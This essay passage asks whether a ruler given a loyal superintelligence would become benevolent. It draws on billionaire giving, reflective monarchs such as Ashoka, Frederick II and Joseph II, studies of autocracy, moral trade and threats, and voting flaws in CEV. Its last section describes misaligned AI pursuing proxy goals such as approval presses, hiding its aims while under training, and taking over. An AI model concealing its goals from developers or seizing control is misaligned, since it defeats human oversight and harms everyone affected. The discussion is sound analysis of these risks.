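Giving has probably risen too. The 50 Americans and couples on the Chronicle of Philanthropy's list of top donors gave or pledged $22.4 billion in 2025, 35 percent more than the top 50 in 2024 after adjusting for inflation (Campbell, Schmitz and McDougle, 2026, *Bill Gates was a top 3 philanthropist last year*). If giving by all billionaires rose by the same proportion, it went from $50 billion to about $67 billion. Depending on which figures are right, billionaires give away between 5 and 9 percent of their estimated income, so the newer data don't change the original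 conclusion much.

The Chronicle's list leaves out MacKenzie Scott, who says she gave $7.1 billion in 2025, because she doesn't supply enough information. According to ThinkAdvisor's *12 Biggest US Mega Donors to Charity in 2025* (2026), it also leaves out several people who made very large donations through their foundations. But it does count pledges and money that donors put into their own foundations, which by law have to spend only 5 percent of their assets each year.

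Assuming a fixed 5 percent return may also make billionaires look more generous than they are. By Forbes's count, their wealth rose by $4 trillion in a single year, partly because more people joined the list. The $50 billion or so they give to charity each year is little more than 1 percent of that increase. Altrata expects billionaires to leave $6.6 trillion to their spouses and children over the next decade, or about 13 times as much per year as they give to charity.

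These numbers don't fit the simple formula, which predicts that people will give away a larger share as they get richer. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that wealth and the share people give are currently only very weakly correlated, and that the correlation may even be negative within rich countries. Only 19 of the 50 donors on the Chronicle's list were also among the 400 richest Americans. A contributor to Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* says that in two earlier periods when wealth became more concentrated, the wealthy kept giving a fairly steady 1 to 1.5 percent a year.

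The optimist can fairly reply that billionaires reinvest most of their income instead of spending it. MacAskill and Moorhouse guess that charity makes up 20 to 50 percent of what billionaires do spend, which is much closer to what the formula predicts. Some may be saving to give more later. Half of the 22 donors who regularly appear on the Chronicle's list have signed the Giving Pledge, a public promise to give away most of their wealth during their lives or in their wills. InvestmentNews' *Wealthy donors stay the course on giving* reports that a new group of AI billionaires, including Anthropic's founders, also say they will give away a large share of their fortunes.

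Billionaires also have some reasons to keep their money that a ruler wouldn't have. A founder who gives away shares may lose control of the company, and even very rich people worry about lawsuits and market crashes. A ruler with a loyal superintelligence could give away a galaxy and be just as safe. But he would also have more to buy for himself, because billionaires can't yet pay for another thousand years of life or a million copies of themselves. So the 6 percent is only weak evidence of what he would do, as MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves say.

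We can infer little about one man from an average. Michael Bloomberg alone gave 19 percent of the $22.4 billion, and the top ten donors gave nearly three-quarters of it. *MacKenzie Scott alone accounted for one-third of America's $19.2 billion in megagifts* (Lake, 2026), which uses a different count, reports that Scott gave a third of the money in the year's largest gifts. If rulers' generosity varied as much as this, the future could depend on whether the ruler resembled Scott or one of the hundreds of billionaires who give very little.

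It would also depend on what he chose to support. The biggest American gifts of 2025 went mainly to universities, hospitals, medical research and the donors' own charitable funds. After the United States government dismantled its foreign aid agency that year, some scholars wondered whether rich donors would replace part of the money. Campbell and colleagues found only one couple among these donors who clearly made foreign aid a high priority: Jeff Bezos's parents, who pledged up to $500 million to UNICEF. Donors may have good reasons for their choices, but they look more like people supporting causes they already love than people searching for whatever would do the most good.

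A gift made out of vanity can still help people. Phil Knight, who founded Nike, and his wife Penny plan to give $2 billion to a cancer institute in Oregon that bears their name, and its patients will benefit whatever it is called. A ruler who wanted glory might also fund hospitals. But if his superintelligence had already cured every disease, he would have to seek glory in some other way.

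## Did absolute rulers of the past improve when they reflected or converted?

Unlike billionaires, kings and emperors commanded armies, and some of them thought hard about right and wrong while they held enormous power. Their reigns come closest to a real test of the optimist's case, though few of these rulers were full autocrats, because nobles, generals and priests could often resist them.

### Rulers who converted

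Ashoka ruled a large Indian empire from about 268 to 232 BCE. Eight years after his coronation he conquered Kalinga, on the east coast, and he later had his account of the war carved on rocks in several parts of the empire. According to this edict (translated by Dhammika in *The Edicts of King Asoka*), 100,000 people were killed, 150,000 were deported, and many more died from other causes. Ashoka writes that he feels "deep remorse" and that even a thousandth of those deaths would now pain him. Ancient kings normally boasted of their victories, and the historian Nayanjot Lahiri, in The Caravan's *Upon This Rock* (2015), thinks the edict overturned the idea of what a king was.

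Ashoka came to believe that he owed happiness to every living being. He provided medicinal herbs for people and animals, and wells and trees along the roads. His officials looked for prisoners who were old or had families to support, and worked to release them. By the 26th year after his coronation he had granted 25 amnesties. By his account, the palace cooks had once killed hundreds of thousands of animals a day, but now killed only two peacocks and sometimes a deer.

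But Ashoka kept the death penalty, as Singh points out in *Inscriptions of Ashoka*, though he gave condemned prisoners three days to appeal or prepare for the next life. He also kept Kalinga. In the same edict in which he repents, he reminds the forest peoples of his empire that he can still punish them. In another translation, *Thirteenth Rock Edict*, he tells them to reform, "lest they be killed". His biographer Patrick Olivelle, quoted in ThePrint's *Making Ashoka Great Again*, concludes that Ashoka regretted the carnage but not the conquest. His masons left out the edict containing his repentance at the two sites in Kalinga where they carved the main series, so the people he had conquered may never have heard the apology.

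Almost everything we know about this conversion comes from Ashoka himself. Olivelle says in Janata Weekly's *Ashoka Was Strong Enough to Say He Was Sorry* that without the edict historians wouldn't know the war had happened, and that Ashoka never says the war made him a more serious Buddhist. Singh calls the casualty figures rhetorical and thinks Ashoka exaggerated how much his subjects had improved. Still, he confessed to a terrible wrong after he had won, when nobody could force him to, which is what the optimist hopes a secure ruler would do. Dhammika believes Ashoka had called himself a Buddhist for at least two years when he attacked. If so, his Buddhism did little to restrain him until he learned what the war had done. If a ruler was willing to look, a superintelligence could show him the results of a war before he started it.

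The Roman emperor Constantine told a bishop that he had seen a cross of light in the sky before the campaign that won him Rome in 312. He came to believe the Christian God had given him victory, and in 313 he and his co-emperor granted Christians freedom of worship. Some of his later laws were humane. He forbade judges to brand convicts on the face, reasoning that the face resembles the beauty of heaven, and he ordered officials to give food and clothing to parents too poor to raise their children.

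Other laws were savage. One ordered officials to pour molten lead down the throat of any nurse who helped a girl elope. Constantine kept slavery, and in 326 he ordered the execution of his eldest son. Because of his new faith, he also exiled bishops who rejected the official account of Christ's divinity, and threatened to execute anyone who hid the writings of Arius, a priest who had disputed it. Nothing suggests that his conversion was insincere, but it made him more dangerous to some people even as it made him kinder to others.

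Akbar, who ruled the Mughal Empire in India from 1556 to 1605, is harder to judge because his best-known reform may have come before most of his reflection. Historians usually date his abolition of the *jizya*, a tax on non-Muslims, to 1564, when he was 21 and needed allies among Hindu princes. Four years later his troops killed perhaps 30,000 people after the siege of Chittor, many of them peasants who had taken refuge in the fort. In 1575 he built a hall for religious debate, inviting Muslim scholars first and later Hindus, Jains, Zoroastrians and Jesuits. He concluded that no single religion had all the truth. One chronicler dates the end of the tax to 1579, after these debates had begun. Akbar protected all these faiths, hunted less and ate less meat, but he kept conquering his neighbours until shortly before he died.

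### Rulers who read philosophy

Frederick II of Prussia did much of his reflecting before he had any power. As crown prince he wrote *Anti-Machiavel*, a rebuttal of Niccolò Machiavelli's ruthless advice to rulers, which Voltaire edited and published in 1740. Frederick called the ruler the first servant of his people, and wrote that a prince who starts a war without just cause is crueller than the worst tyrant. He became king that May and restricted torture within days. In December he invaded Silesia, a rich Austrian province. His biographer Tim Blanning, quoted in a Washington Free Beacon review, notes that this was less than three months after the book came out.

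Frederick could do this without renouncing his book. It allows a prince to fight for a disputed claim, and he had an old one to parts of Silesia. A few months later, he admitted in a letter to a friend that he had wanted glory and liked the thought of seeing his name in the newspapers and later in history. Austria wasn't about to attack him, so he didn't go to war out of fear. The protection of a loyal superintelligence therefore wouldn't have removed his motive, and its help would have made the war much easier to win.

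At home, Frederick often kept his word. He let people believe what they liked and even sponsored Catholic churches in a Protestant country, though The National Interest's *On the Fritz* adds that he treated people dictatorially. He thought serfdom, which bound peasants to a lord's land, was an abomination, and in 1763 he ordered Pomerania's landowners to abolish it. They protested that their peasants would leave and the army would lose recruits. Frederick gave way because he relied on their families for his officers.

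Catherine II, who took the Russian throne in a coup in 1762, read the French philosophers. In 1767 she published the *Nakaz*, a set of principles for an assembly that was to write new laws. In it she condemned torture and said that the law should treat all citizens equally. Her drafts had gone further against serfdom, but her advisers crossed out a great deal. That August, her government banned serfs from petitioning her against their masters, under penalty of flogging and exile. Noble deputies in the assembly defended their right to own serfs. She suspended the assembly in 1768, when war with Turkey broke out, before it had produced a code of laws.

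In 1773 a Cossack named Pugachev, who claimed to be Catherine's dead husband, promised the serfs freedom and led a huge revolt. His followers killed more than a thousand nobles before the army defeated them. Catherine relied more on the nobility after that, and her charter of 1785 confirmed that nobles did not have to serve the state and could not be flogged. When Alexander Radishchev published an attack on serfdom in 1790, she exiled him to Siberia.

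Catherine the Great had good reason to fear the nobles, because noble officers had put her on the throne and could have removed her. But fear doesn't explain everything she did for them. She gave away hundreds of thousands of peasants, some to generals whose loyalty she needed, but others to former lovers.

Joseph II of Austria went further than either of them. In 1781 he let Protestants and Orthodox Christians worship in private and let serfs in Bohemia marry, move away and learn a trade without their lord's permission. A decree of 1789 replaced forced labour with money payments for many peasants and let them keep about 70 percent of what their land produced.

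Joseph was just as determined about things his subjects hated. He made German the language of government in Hungary and closed hundreds of monasteries. To save wood, he ordered parishes to bury the dead in sacks, using a reusable coffin with a trapdoor in the bottom. People were so outraged that he withdrew the order within months. By the end of 1789 the Austrian Netherlands had rebelled, the Hungarian nobles were close to rebelling, and much of the army was fighting the Ottomans. In January 1790, a few weeks before he died, Joseph revoked most of his reforms in Hungary, but he kept religious toleration and the serfs' personal freedom.

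With a superintelligence, Joseph II would have revoked none of his reforms. Peasants would have kept 70 percent of their income, but Hungarians would have had to accept German as the language of government and probably reusable coffins as well.

Joseph's younger brother Leopold, who ruled Tuscany, had read much the same books on punishment as Joseph but learned more from results. Tuscany had carried out no executions for about ten years, and Leopold saw that serious crime had not increased. In 1786 he abolished the death penalty, along with torture. Joseph abolished the death penalty for most crimes the next year, partly because he thought a life of misery would deter people better. His courts sent convicts to haul barges up the Danube, and many died doing it.

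Leopold also spent years on a constitution that would have given an elected assembly a say over laws and taxes. Of the rulers in this section, he came closest to limiting his own power by choice. But Joseph objected, and Leopold still hadn't put the constitution into force when he left Tuscany in 1790 to succeed him.

Alexander I of Russia, Catherine's grandson, changed direction more than once. A Swiss republican tutored him, and as a young man he hated despotism and dreamed of giving Russia a constitution and retiring to a cottage on the Rhine. He became tsar in 1801, after conspirators whose plot he knew about murdered his father. He abolished torture, and his adviser Mikhail Speransky drafted a plan for elected assemblies. Alexander put most of the plan off, and after conservative nobles turned against Speransky, he exiled him in 1812.

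Napoleon's invasion of Russia in 1812 turned Alexander I to the Bible. At first he was both devout and liberal. He gave Poland a constitution in 1815 and hinted in 1818 that Russia would get one too. But in 1820 revolutions broke out in southern Europe and one of his guards regiments mutinied. He came to see revolution as a conspiracy against Christianity, supported armed intervention against it and let officials purge the universities. In 1822 he restored the landlords' right to send serfs to Siberia. He also forced hundreds of thousands of peasants and soldiers into military settlements with brutal discipline, and believed he was giving them a better life.

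Alexander seems to have been sincere both as a liberal and as a reactionary. An optimist can blame the mutiny for his later views and argue that a ruler with a loyal superintelligence would have no mutinies to fear. But the mutiny doesn't explain the settlements, which he began before it and defended as a kindness.

### What outlived them

Most of these rulers wanted their reforms to be permanent. How long the reforms lasted depended largely on who came next:

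| Ruler | Reform | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Ashoka | Gave up wars of conquest and urged his descendants to do the same | His dynasty fell about 45 years after his death |
| Constantine | Freedom and favour for Christianity | It survived one hostile emperor and became the state religion in 380 |
| Akbar | End of the tax on non-Muslims | His great-grandson Aurangzeb brought the tax back in 1679 |
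| Frederick II | Restriction of torture | He ended it completely in the 1750s, and it stayed abolished |
| Joseph II | Toleration and personal freedom for serfs | Both lasted, but Leopold repealed the 1789 decree on peasants' labour within months |
| Leopold | End of the death penalty in Tuscany | Tuscany restored it for rioters in 1790, after he had left |
| Alexander I | An 1803 law that let landlords free their serfs | It stayed in force, but landlords used it to free only about 47,000 men in his reign |

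Aurangzeb came to power by defeating his brothers. One of them, Dara Shikoh, shared Akbar's curiosity about other religions and had worked on a Persian translation of Hindu scriptures. He was a poor general, and Aurangzeb had him killed. If Dara had won, the tax would probably not have returned when it did.

A ruler who never died would have no successor like Aurangzeb to undo his work, but also none to correct his mistakes. Ashoka hoped that his descendants would follow his rules until the end of the world, and a superintelligence could have made sure they did. That would have made his hospitals and amnesties permanent, along with executions and his disapproval of most festivals.

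### How rarely autocrats gave up power by choice

These are only a few famous people, but political scientists have looked for patterns in much larger groups. Treisman (2020), in *Democracy by mistake*, studied 270 episodes since 1800 in which a country became more democratic. He used eight definitions of democratization and more than 2,000 sources, including memoirs, diaries and newspapers. For each episode, he judged whether the rulers had chosen to share power or had lost it through a mistake, meaning they had a better way to get what they wanted and didn't take it.

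On average across the eight definitions, mistakes contributed to 74 percent of the episodes, rulers democratized deliberately in 23 percent, and in the other 3 percent they fell from power without making a clear mistake.

Some of the mistakes were huge. In 1848 King Louis-Philippe of France refused to extend the vote from about 0.5 percent of the population to 0.8 percent, according to Asterisk's *Democracy by Mistake*, Treisman's own popular account of the research. He soon had to flee to England in disguise. General Pinochet of Chile called a vote on his own rule because he was sure he would win, and was furious when he lost.

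Even the rulers in the 23 percent had reasons to step back other than reflection on justice. In about two-thirds of those cases, they had reasons such as foreign occupation or international pressure. The rest fit at least one of five theories in which sharing power serves the ruler's own interests, for example by preventing a revolution or ending a long deadlock. Some rulers may also have had moral reasons, which Treisman was not trying to measure. He also classed a case as deliberate whenever the ruler stayed in office until reform began and had made no clear mistake.

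The study covers only countries that became more democratic, so it can't show what share of all autocrats gave up power willingly. A ruler can also improve without democratizing, as Ashoka did. But the study's main finding weakens the case for optimism, because if about three-quarters of these transitions depended partly on a ruler's mistakes, a superintelligence that gave rulers excellent advice on keeping power would prevent most of them. It would have advised Louis-Philippe to grant the 0.8 percent, which might have kept him on the throne until his death.

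Treisman found in another paper that reformist autocrats tend either to democratize or to lose power fairly quickly, so those who last a long time are rarely reformers. The danger of reform may explain why few reformers have ruled for decades with a free hand, which partly supports the optimist's case. A loyal superintelligence could keep a reformer in power, but it could do the same for autocrats who don't reform.

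### How much depends on the individual

If countries developed the same way whoever was in charge, a dictator's character wouldn't matter much. This is hard to test by comparing good and bad rulers, because the economy also affects whether a ruler stays in power. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents, since the timing of these deaths doesn't depend on the economy. They found 57 such deaths between 1945 and 2000 with enough data, and compared economic growth in the five years before and after each one.

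Growth changed more around these deaths than it normally did in the same countries. Jones and Olken estimate that a leader who is one standard deviation better raises growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year, or 2.1 points among autocrats. The effect was strongest in autocracies without parties or a legislature. They detected no effect for democratic leaders, though the sample included too few to rule out a small effect.

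An economy that grows by 2 percent a year is 49 percent larger after twenty years, while one that grows 2.1 points faster, at 4.1 percent, is 123 percent larger. China's economy grew by 1.7 percent a year under Mao in the period the data cover, and by 5.9 percent a year afterwards.

Growth sometimes rose and sometimes fell after a leader's death, and the average change was almost exactly zero. Neither a leader's age nor time in office predicted the change. So the data give no sign that rulers generally get better or worse at managing an economy the longer they rule. They do suggest that a ruler's personal qualities matter more when fewer people can stop him. That makes it risky to judge a particular ruler by the average, and *Leader Value Added* points out that the result is weak evidence of any individual leader's contribution. Growth is also a poor measure of goodness, because a ruler can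 double incomes while imprisoning large numbers of people.

### From kings to a ruler with a superintelligence

The blocked reforms are the best evidence for optimism. Frederick tried to end serfdom in Pomerania, Catherine wanted to ease it, and Joseph did a good deal about it before he ran out of time and allies. All three depended on nobles who owned serfs, as coalition theory would predict, so their achievements understate how much reform they wanted. If a loyal machine had done the nobles' work, some serfs would probably have been free decades earlier.

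Sceptics can answer that the same cases show how little the rulers were willing to risk to do right. Frederick risked his army and his throne for Silesia, but gave up on freeing the Pomeranian serfs after some landowners complained. He cared about the serfs, but he cared much more about glory. A ruler with a superintelligence could free people without risking anything. But he would still have other uses for them, and if he wanted to do right only mildly, he might keep them unfree for the sake of something he wanted more.

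Popular pressure also produced some of the reforms that rulers took credit for. Bohemian peasants revolted in 1775, and the government cut their labour duties that year, six years before Joseph gave them personal freedom. Foreign opinion influenced rulers too. Frederick and Catherine both wrote to Voltaire and wanted educated Europeans to admire them. A ruler who controlled the world would have nobody to fear and no foreign public to impress, so he would lose some useful motives along with some bad ones.

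The known cases may overstate how often reflection improved rulers, because a king who reads philosophy and then frees prisoners usually makes a better story than one who reads it and carries on as before. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 rulers reflected seriously and 100 became much better. If historians remember 80 of those 100 but only 45 of the other 900, then 64 percent of the remembered rulers improved, compared with 10 percent of all those who reflected. Nobody knows the real numbers. Some of the accounts also come from the rulers themselves or their admirers. Ashoka had his own account carved in stone, Catherine wrote memoirs, and the bishop who recorded Constantine's vision wrote to praise him.

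None of these rulers had anything like the conditions the optimist describes. Akbar reigned for 49 years and Frederick for 46, and both spent much of that time at war. Their advisers feared them or wanted pensions and promotions. A vain man might need two centuries of honest conversation to become kind, and no king has had that. So the record can neither refute nor support the claim that a ruler would become good in the end, though Catherine and Alexander both grew more repressive as they aged.

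The record is better evidence of what rulers might do early on, before reflecting for long. Even at their most enlightened, these rulers all held some views that now look terrible, and most were confident enough to impose them. If Constantine had received a superintelligence in the year he told judges to stop branding faces, he could have made both that law and slavery permanent.

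## Does it matter that only one person's values count?

Suppose a lottery picks the ruler from everyone alive. He hasn't had to purge rivals to gain power, so he is as likely to be kind as anyone else. Suppose also that 20 percent of people would reach good values if they reflected, and would act on them. The lottery then has a 20 percent chance of giving one of these people control of everything, and otherwise they control nothing.

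Now suppose everyone gets an equal share of the world's resources instead. The people who would reach good values are then certain to control 20 percent. If twice the resources produce twice the value, both arrangements have the same expected value, since a 20 percent chance of controlling everything is worth as much on average as certain control of 20 percent. Someone who dislikes gambling with the whole future would prefer equal shares, but the single ruler is no worse on average until people can trade.

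### Buying a better future

In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) describes two friends who disagree about what matters. Victoria is a vegetarian because she wants to reduce the suffering of farm animals. Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty, and doesn't think animals matter morally. They agree that he will give up meat if she gives 1 percent of her income to the poor. Each makes a small sacrifice for something they value much more. Ord calls this moral trade because their different moral views make the deal possible.

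Such deals are rare today, partly because people can't easily check them. Victoria can't know, for example, whether Paul would have given up meat anyway. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect superintelligences to remove many of the obstacles by finding deals that nobody had thought of and making contracts that nobody can break. They think a nearly ideal future is more likely to come from trade between people with different values than from everyone coming to agree.

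To see how much trade could add, suppose that 1 percent of all resources are near Earth and the rest are in distant galaxies. The 80 percent of people who don't reach good values want homes, gardens and monuments near Earth, and have almost no use for distant galaxies. The other 20 percent want to create as many good lives as possible, and don't mind where. They trade their fifth of the nearby resources for the majority's four-fifths of the distant ones. This raises their share of all resources from 20 percent to 99 percent, and gives the majority all the resources near Earth.

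A single ruler who belonged to the majority would have no reason to make this swap, because he would already own everything near Earth. He might give the distant galaxies away, since he would have little use for them. But if he preferred to leave them empty, nobody would have anything to trade for them.

Trade could also help those who have nothing to sell. Suppose the majority uses its 80 units of resources to run digital workers, and giving them good lives would take an extra 0.8 units. The majority doesn't care enough to spend that, but the minority could cover it with 4 percent of its own 20 units. Under a single ruler from the majority, there would be no minority with resources to do this, and the workers would stay miserable.

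MacAskill and Moorhouse consider cases in which as few as one person in a million reaches the right values and wants to act on them. The lottery would almost never pick such a person, but a population of 8 billion would include about 8,000 of them, and they could trade for whatever others would give up for little in return. Even a small increase in the number of rulers helps. If each ruler has an independent 20 percent chance of reaching good values, the chance that at least one does is 67 percent with five rulers and 99 percent with twenty.

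But the swap of galaxies works only because the majority doesn't want the distant ones. If its members wanted a shrine in every galaxy, they would have no reason to sell, and the minority would be back to 20 percent. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect such wants to become more common as people grow rich enough to satisfy their other wants. They add that similar values can make trade harder. For example, if Annie and Bob both want to fill the universe with worship, but of different gods, no act of worship serves both. Either could trade more easily with Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment.

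The same resources can sometimes satisfy people with different values. People who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom might together create a society whose members are blissful and wise. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that this would often work if each group wanted something very specific.

The minority also needs secure rights to its share. If people shared power by majority vote, the 80 percent could take everything or outlaw whatever the minority valued most. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* compares such a prohibition to the bans on MDMA and psychedelic drugs in most rich countries. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters might consider these drugs the best things money can buy.

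### Threats

Moral trade can reward bad behaviour. Ord points out that someone who doesn't care about animals might start eating meat in the hope that a vegetarian will pay him to stop. The owner of the digital workers could likewise make them more miserable so that others will pay him more to make them happy.

A trade can turn into a threat. In an example from MacAskill and Moorhouse, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so she threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless he gives her some of his resources. If he refuses, the animals suffer. If he agrees, she uses the resources for things he considers worthless. By Bob's values, both outcomes are worse than a world without Alice.

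The 2025 paper *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI could make blackmail much easier, and that this would favour callous groups. A group that values many people's lives can't credibly threaten to destroy them. So the minority with good values could lose most of its resources even if nobody carried out a threat.

Threats could be even worse if people carried them out. Suppose 1 percent of all resources went into carrying out threats, and each unit spent on hurting people did 100 times as much harm as a unit spent well did good. The harm would be slightly more than all the good the minority could do with its 99 percent. Someone who accepted these numbers would prefer the lottery, as long as the rulers it might pick were merely selfish. A single ruler has nobody to bargain with, so nobody on Earth can threaten him, but a cruel ruler can hurt people without making threats.

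AI developers may be able to make threats less harmful. One method, discussed in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026), is to give an AI an extra goal that draws threats away from what its owner really cares about. For example, Bob's AI might care as much about preventing Alice from burning her own money as about preventing her from hurting animals. She could then threaten to burn the money instead, and if the bargaining failed, no animal would suffer. But Bob could still lose resources to her. MacAskill and Moorhouse say there is little public research on threats, partly because writing about them may encourage people to make them. They aren't sure that groups with different values would agree on laws to prevent threats.

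### Criticism the ruler can't switch off

Trade helps people who own something and people whom owners care about. Slaves owned nothing, and the law treated them as property, but they helped end slavery by speaking and organising against it. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that much past moral progress came from similar campaigns, including strikes.

Strikers show their employer how bad conditions are and tell him why they should change, and he loses money until he changes them. A superintelligence could give a ruler that kind of information and argument, probably better than any striker could. But if it is loyal to him, it won't penalize him for ignoring them.

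The 2025 paper *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* shows one way an AI might speak for other people. With one of its prompts, a language model lists everyone involved in a situation and the possible ways of handling it. The model then simulates a negotiation among them to find a solution that benefits everyone, and treats the result as the moral answer. The ruler who wants to turn an inhabited moon into a private lake could try this before evicting anyone. The simulated residents might point out that an empty moon nearby would make just as good a lake.

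In one way, an AI could work better than real protest, because it could speak for chickens and for digital minds designed never to complain. A ruler who listened to it might notice a wrong that a whole electorate had missed.

But the ruler decides who takes part. If he has told the AI that digital servants are only tools, it may leave them out of the negotiation. He could also silence the AI with a single instruction, whereas Catherine II had to threaten serfs with flogging to stop their petitions. The real residents of the moon could at least refuse to leave, which would force him to notice them.

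A commenter on *many individual cevs are probably quite bad* is more hopeful. The commenter thought that about half of the hereditary rulers they looked at, who had lived without much pressure, ruled fairly well, while the others listened to the nobles around them and neglected the common people. The commenter expects an unbiased AI friend to free a ruler from the nobles' influence at least sometimes. Another commenter asks how far to trust this history, since people like to believe that a just king was deceived by his advisers, and often have an interest in saying so. An AI friend could do a lot for a king who really was deceived, but much less for one who knew how the peasants lived and preferred the company of nobles.

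### Why Yudkowsky would include everyone

Yudkowsky's other reasons for basing CEV on all of humanity don't require most people to have good values. One is fairness. He thinks the programmers of the first superintelligence are ordinary people who deserve no more say than anyone else. He imagines a man called Dennis who objects that it would be fair for Dennis to own the world. Yudkowsky replies by asking for general advice that doesn't name the adviser. Under that rule, even a completely selfish person should advise him to ignore people like Dennis, because otherwise the world would go to somebody else.

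An autocrat would have trouble passing this test. He could propose that the world should belong to whoever commands the strongest army, but he would hate that rule if a rival had the strongest army. But he can refuse to take the test.

Another reason is that people can correct a decision they all have a part in. Yudkowsky argues that an AI that starts from everyone's extrapolated wishes could later give each person a separate world, if people wanted that. If it began with separate worlds, no shared process would remain to change the rules between them. He also expects CEV to give way to direct voting once people are wise enough to vote for what they would want on reflection. An autocrat could also hand over power, but his subjects would have to wait for him to decide to.

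Yudkowsky also wanted to avoid giving people a reason to fight over the first superintelligence. Suppose two countries are equally likely to build it, and the winner gets everything, which each values at 100. If one country skips its safety tests, its chance of winning rises to 60 percent, but it creates a 5 percent risk of a disaster that leaves nothing for anyone. Skipping the tests is worth 0.95 × 60 = 57 to that country, compared with 50 if it runs them. The other country has the same incentive. If both skip the tests, neither gains an advantage, and the risk of disaster is about twice as high.

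If the winner's AI will serve both countries equally, each can expect 50 whoever wins. Skipping the tests would then reduce this to 47.5, so neither country has a reason to skip them. This works only if each country believes the other would share. Yudkowsky admitted he didn't know whether even cautious and well-meaning projects would find something to fight over.

Habryka accepts much of this, despite his optimism about Putin. He thinks broad representation matters, and that handing the future to whoever races fastest would encourage arms races. He wonders whether people should commit to destroying everything rather than let it go to those who took the worst risks to win. So even if a dictator's future might turn out fairly well, it could still be a mistake to let dictators know they can keep whatever they seize.

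### How a parliament could reward cruelty

Including everyone can go badly wrong if the rules for settling disagreements are bad. In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Cederborg (2023) found such a flaw in a version of CEV that works like a parliament. Each person has a delegate who perfectly represents what that person would want on reflection. The delegates negotiate and then vote on what the AI should do. They have to act as if the AI will carry out one vote drawn at random, although it will actually count the votes. This rule gives minorities some bargaining power, without which any narrow majority could do whatever it liked to everyone else.

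Suppose there are 1,000 delegates, and one represents a fanatic who wants all the others to suffer in hell. With invented numbers, they might score the options like this:

| Outcome | Fanatic's score | Score of each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| A good world | 0 | 0 |
| A mild hell | 2 | −100 |
| The worst possible hell | 1,000 | −1,000,000 |

If the 999 vote for a good world and the fanatic's delegate votes for the worst hell, all the delegates have to act as if the worst hell has a 1 in 1,000 chance. That prospect is worth 1 to the fanatic and −1,000 to each of the others. Both sides prefer a guaranteed mild hell, which is worth 2 to the fanatic and −100 to each of the others. So all 1,000 delegates vote for the mild hell and the AI creates it, even though the 999 would have won the vote if they had ignored the fanatic.

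The fanatic has this power because he wants something that everyone else finds unbearable. A delegate whose client only wanted more cake could get much less from the others. Cederborg notes that even the "mild" hell could be horrific, as long as the AI could think of something far worse.

Cederborg proposes that the AI count a wish about someone only if the wish shows concern for that person's well-being or that person agrees to let it count. The fanatic's wish to hurt the other 999 would then not count, and his delegate would have nothing to threaten them with. The rule might also need to cover people who don't yet have delegates, since a fanatic could wish to create new sinners and punish them.

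The parliament's flaw doesn't make a single ruler safer. If a lottery actually picked one of the 1,000 people to rule, the other 999 would face a 1 in 1,000 chance of the worst hell, giving them an average score of −1,000. Even the flawed parliament is better for them, at −100. With Cederborg's rule, they could have the good world. A ruler could tell his AI to follow the same rule, but a fanatic wouldn't want to, and nobody could outvote him.

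## Would a misaligned AI's values be worse?

Premise 6 requires only that the ruler do better than a misaligned AI, which is a lower standard than doing better than a parliament. Many people who study AI think almost anyone could meet it, because they expect a misaligned AI to create nothing of value.

### How an AI could come to want worthless things

Developers train an AI by rewarding it for good behaviour, but they can't see what it wants, and different goals can produce the same behaviour. One system meant to find tumours in medical images learned to find rulers instead, because doctors had often placed one beside a tumour. A helpful AI might likewise want people to thrive or want them to press the approval button, and in training both goals would usually earn the same rewards.

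A superintelligence that wanted approvals could easily get them without making anyone happy. It could build machines that pressed the approval button a trillion times a second, and it would then no longer need people. Most ways of arranging a galaxy contain nobody who is happy, so an AI that isn't aiming at happiness is unlikely to produce much of it.

The AI may also hide what it wants. Once it understands that developers alter systems that misbehave, it has a reason to behave well whether it wants to help people or to make paperclips. If so, the good behavior of today's chatbots is very weak evidence of what a superintelligence would do after taking over.

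The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) makes an argument of this kind, in which training leaves an AI with a tangle of strange drives. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, an essay replying to it, accepts that alien motives make an AI's behaviour harder to predict in new situations. But it offers some reassurance, citing how well developers have aligned current systems and how well AI generally copes with situations that its training didn't cover. That reassurance is limited because no AI has yet been in a position to take over the world.

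### Whether the machines themselves might matter

Extinction caused by an AI differs from extinction caused by an asteroid because, as *The standard case for delaying AI* points out, the AI could go on to build an advanced civilization whose members might create a great deal of moral value. That would depend on what the members were like and what they wanted.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked in 2018 which misaligned AIs people could reasonably hand the universe to. He thinks comparing AIs to corporations is just as realistic as the optimists' usual picture of them as humanity's children, making strange art of their own among the stars. He imagines an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and maximizing some machine version of profit. He also warns against confusing an AI whose experiences matter morally with an AI that wants good things to happen, since a conscious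 AI could deserve kind treatment and still be a terrible choice to put in charge.

Still, Christiano thought some misaligned AIs would be acceptable. Suppose people simulated the evolution of an intelligent species and then gave it control of the real world. Its values would be strange to us, but it would have come from much the same process as humans. Someone who believes in the golden rule might treat it as they would want aliens to treat us. Nobody is planning to build AI this way. When pressed for a number, Christiano guessed that misaligned AIs flourishing on their own terms might recover 25 percent of the value lost by failing to align them, but he said further thought could move his guess to zero or above 90 percent.

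Christiano nevertheless preferred aligned AI, because it would let people keep thinking before they did anything irreversible. This reason is much weaker when the AI is aligned to a dictator, because he would then decide whether humanity's options stay open.

In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Matthew Barnett (2024) argues that misaligned AIs may be no worse than humans to total utilitarians, who want as much well-being as possible, no matter whose it is. He sees wanting a luxury watch as no nobler than wanting a paperclip, but getting either could make someone happy, so a civilization of conscious paperclip makers who loved their work might contain a lot of happiness. Barnett doubts that consciousness is rare, since it seems to have evolved separately in humans and octopuses, whose last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm. He also expects AIs that learn from human writing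 to pick up human ideas about what matters, even if their preferences don't exactly match ours.

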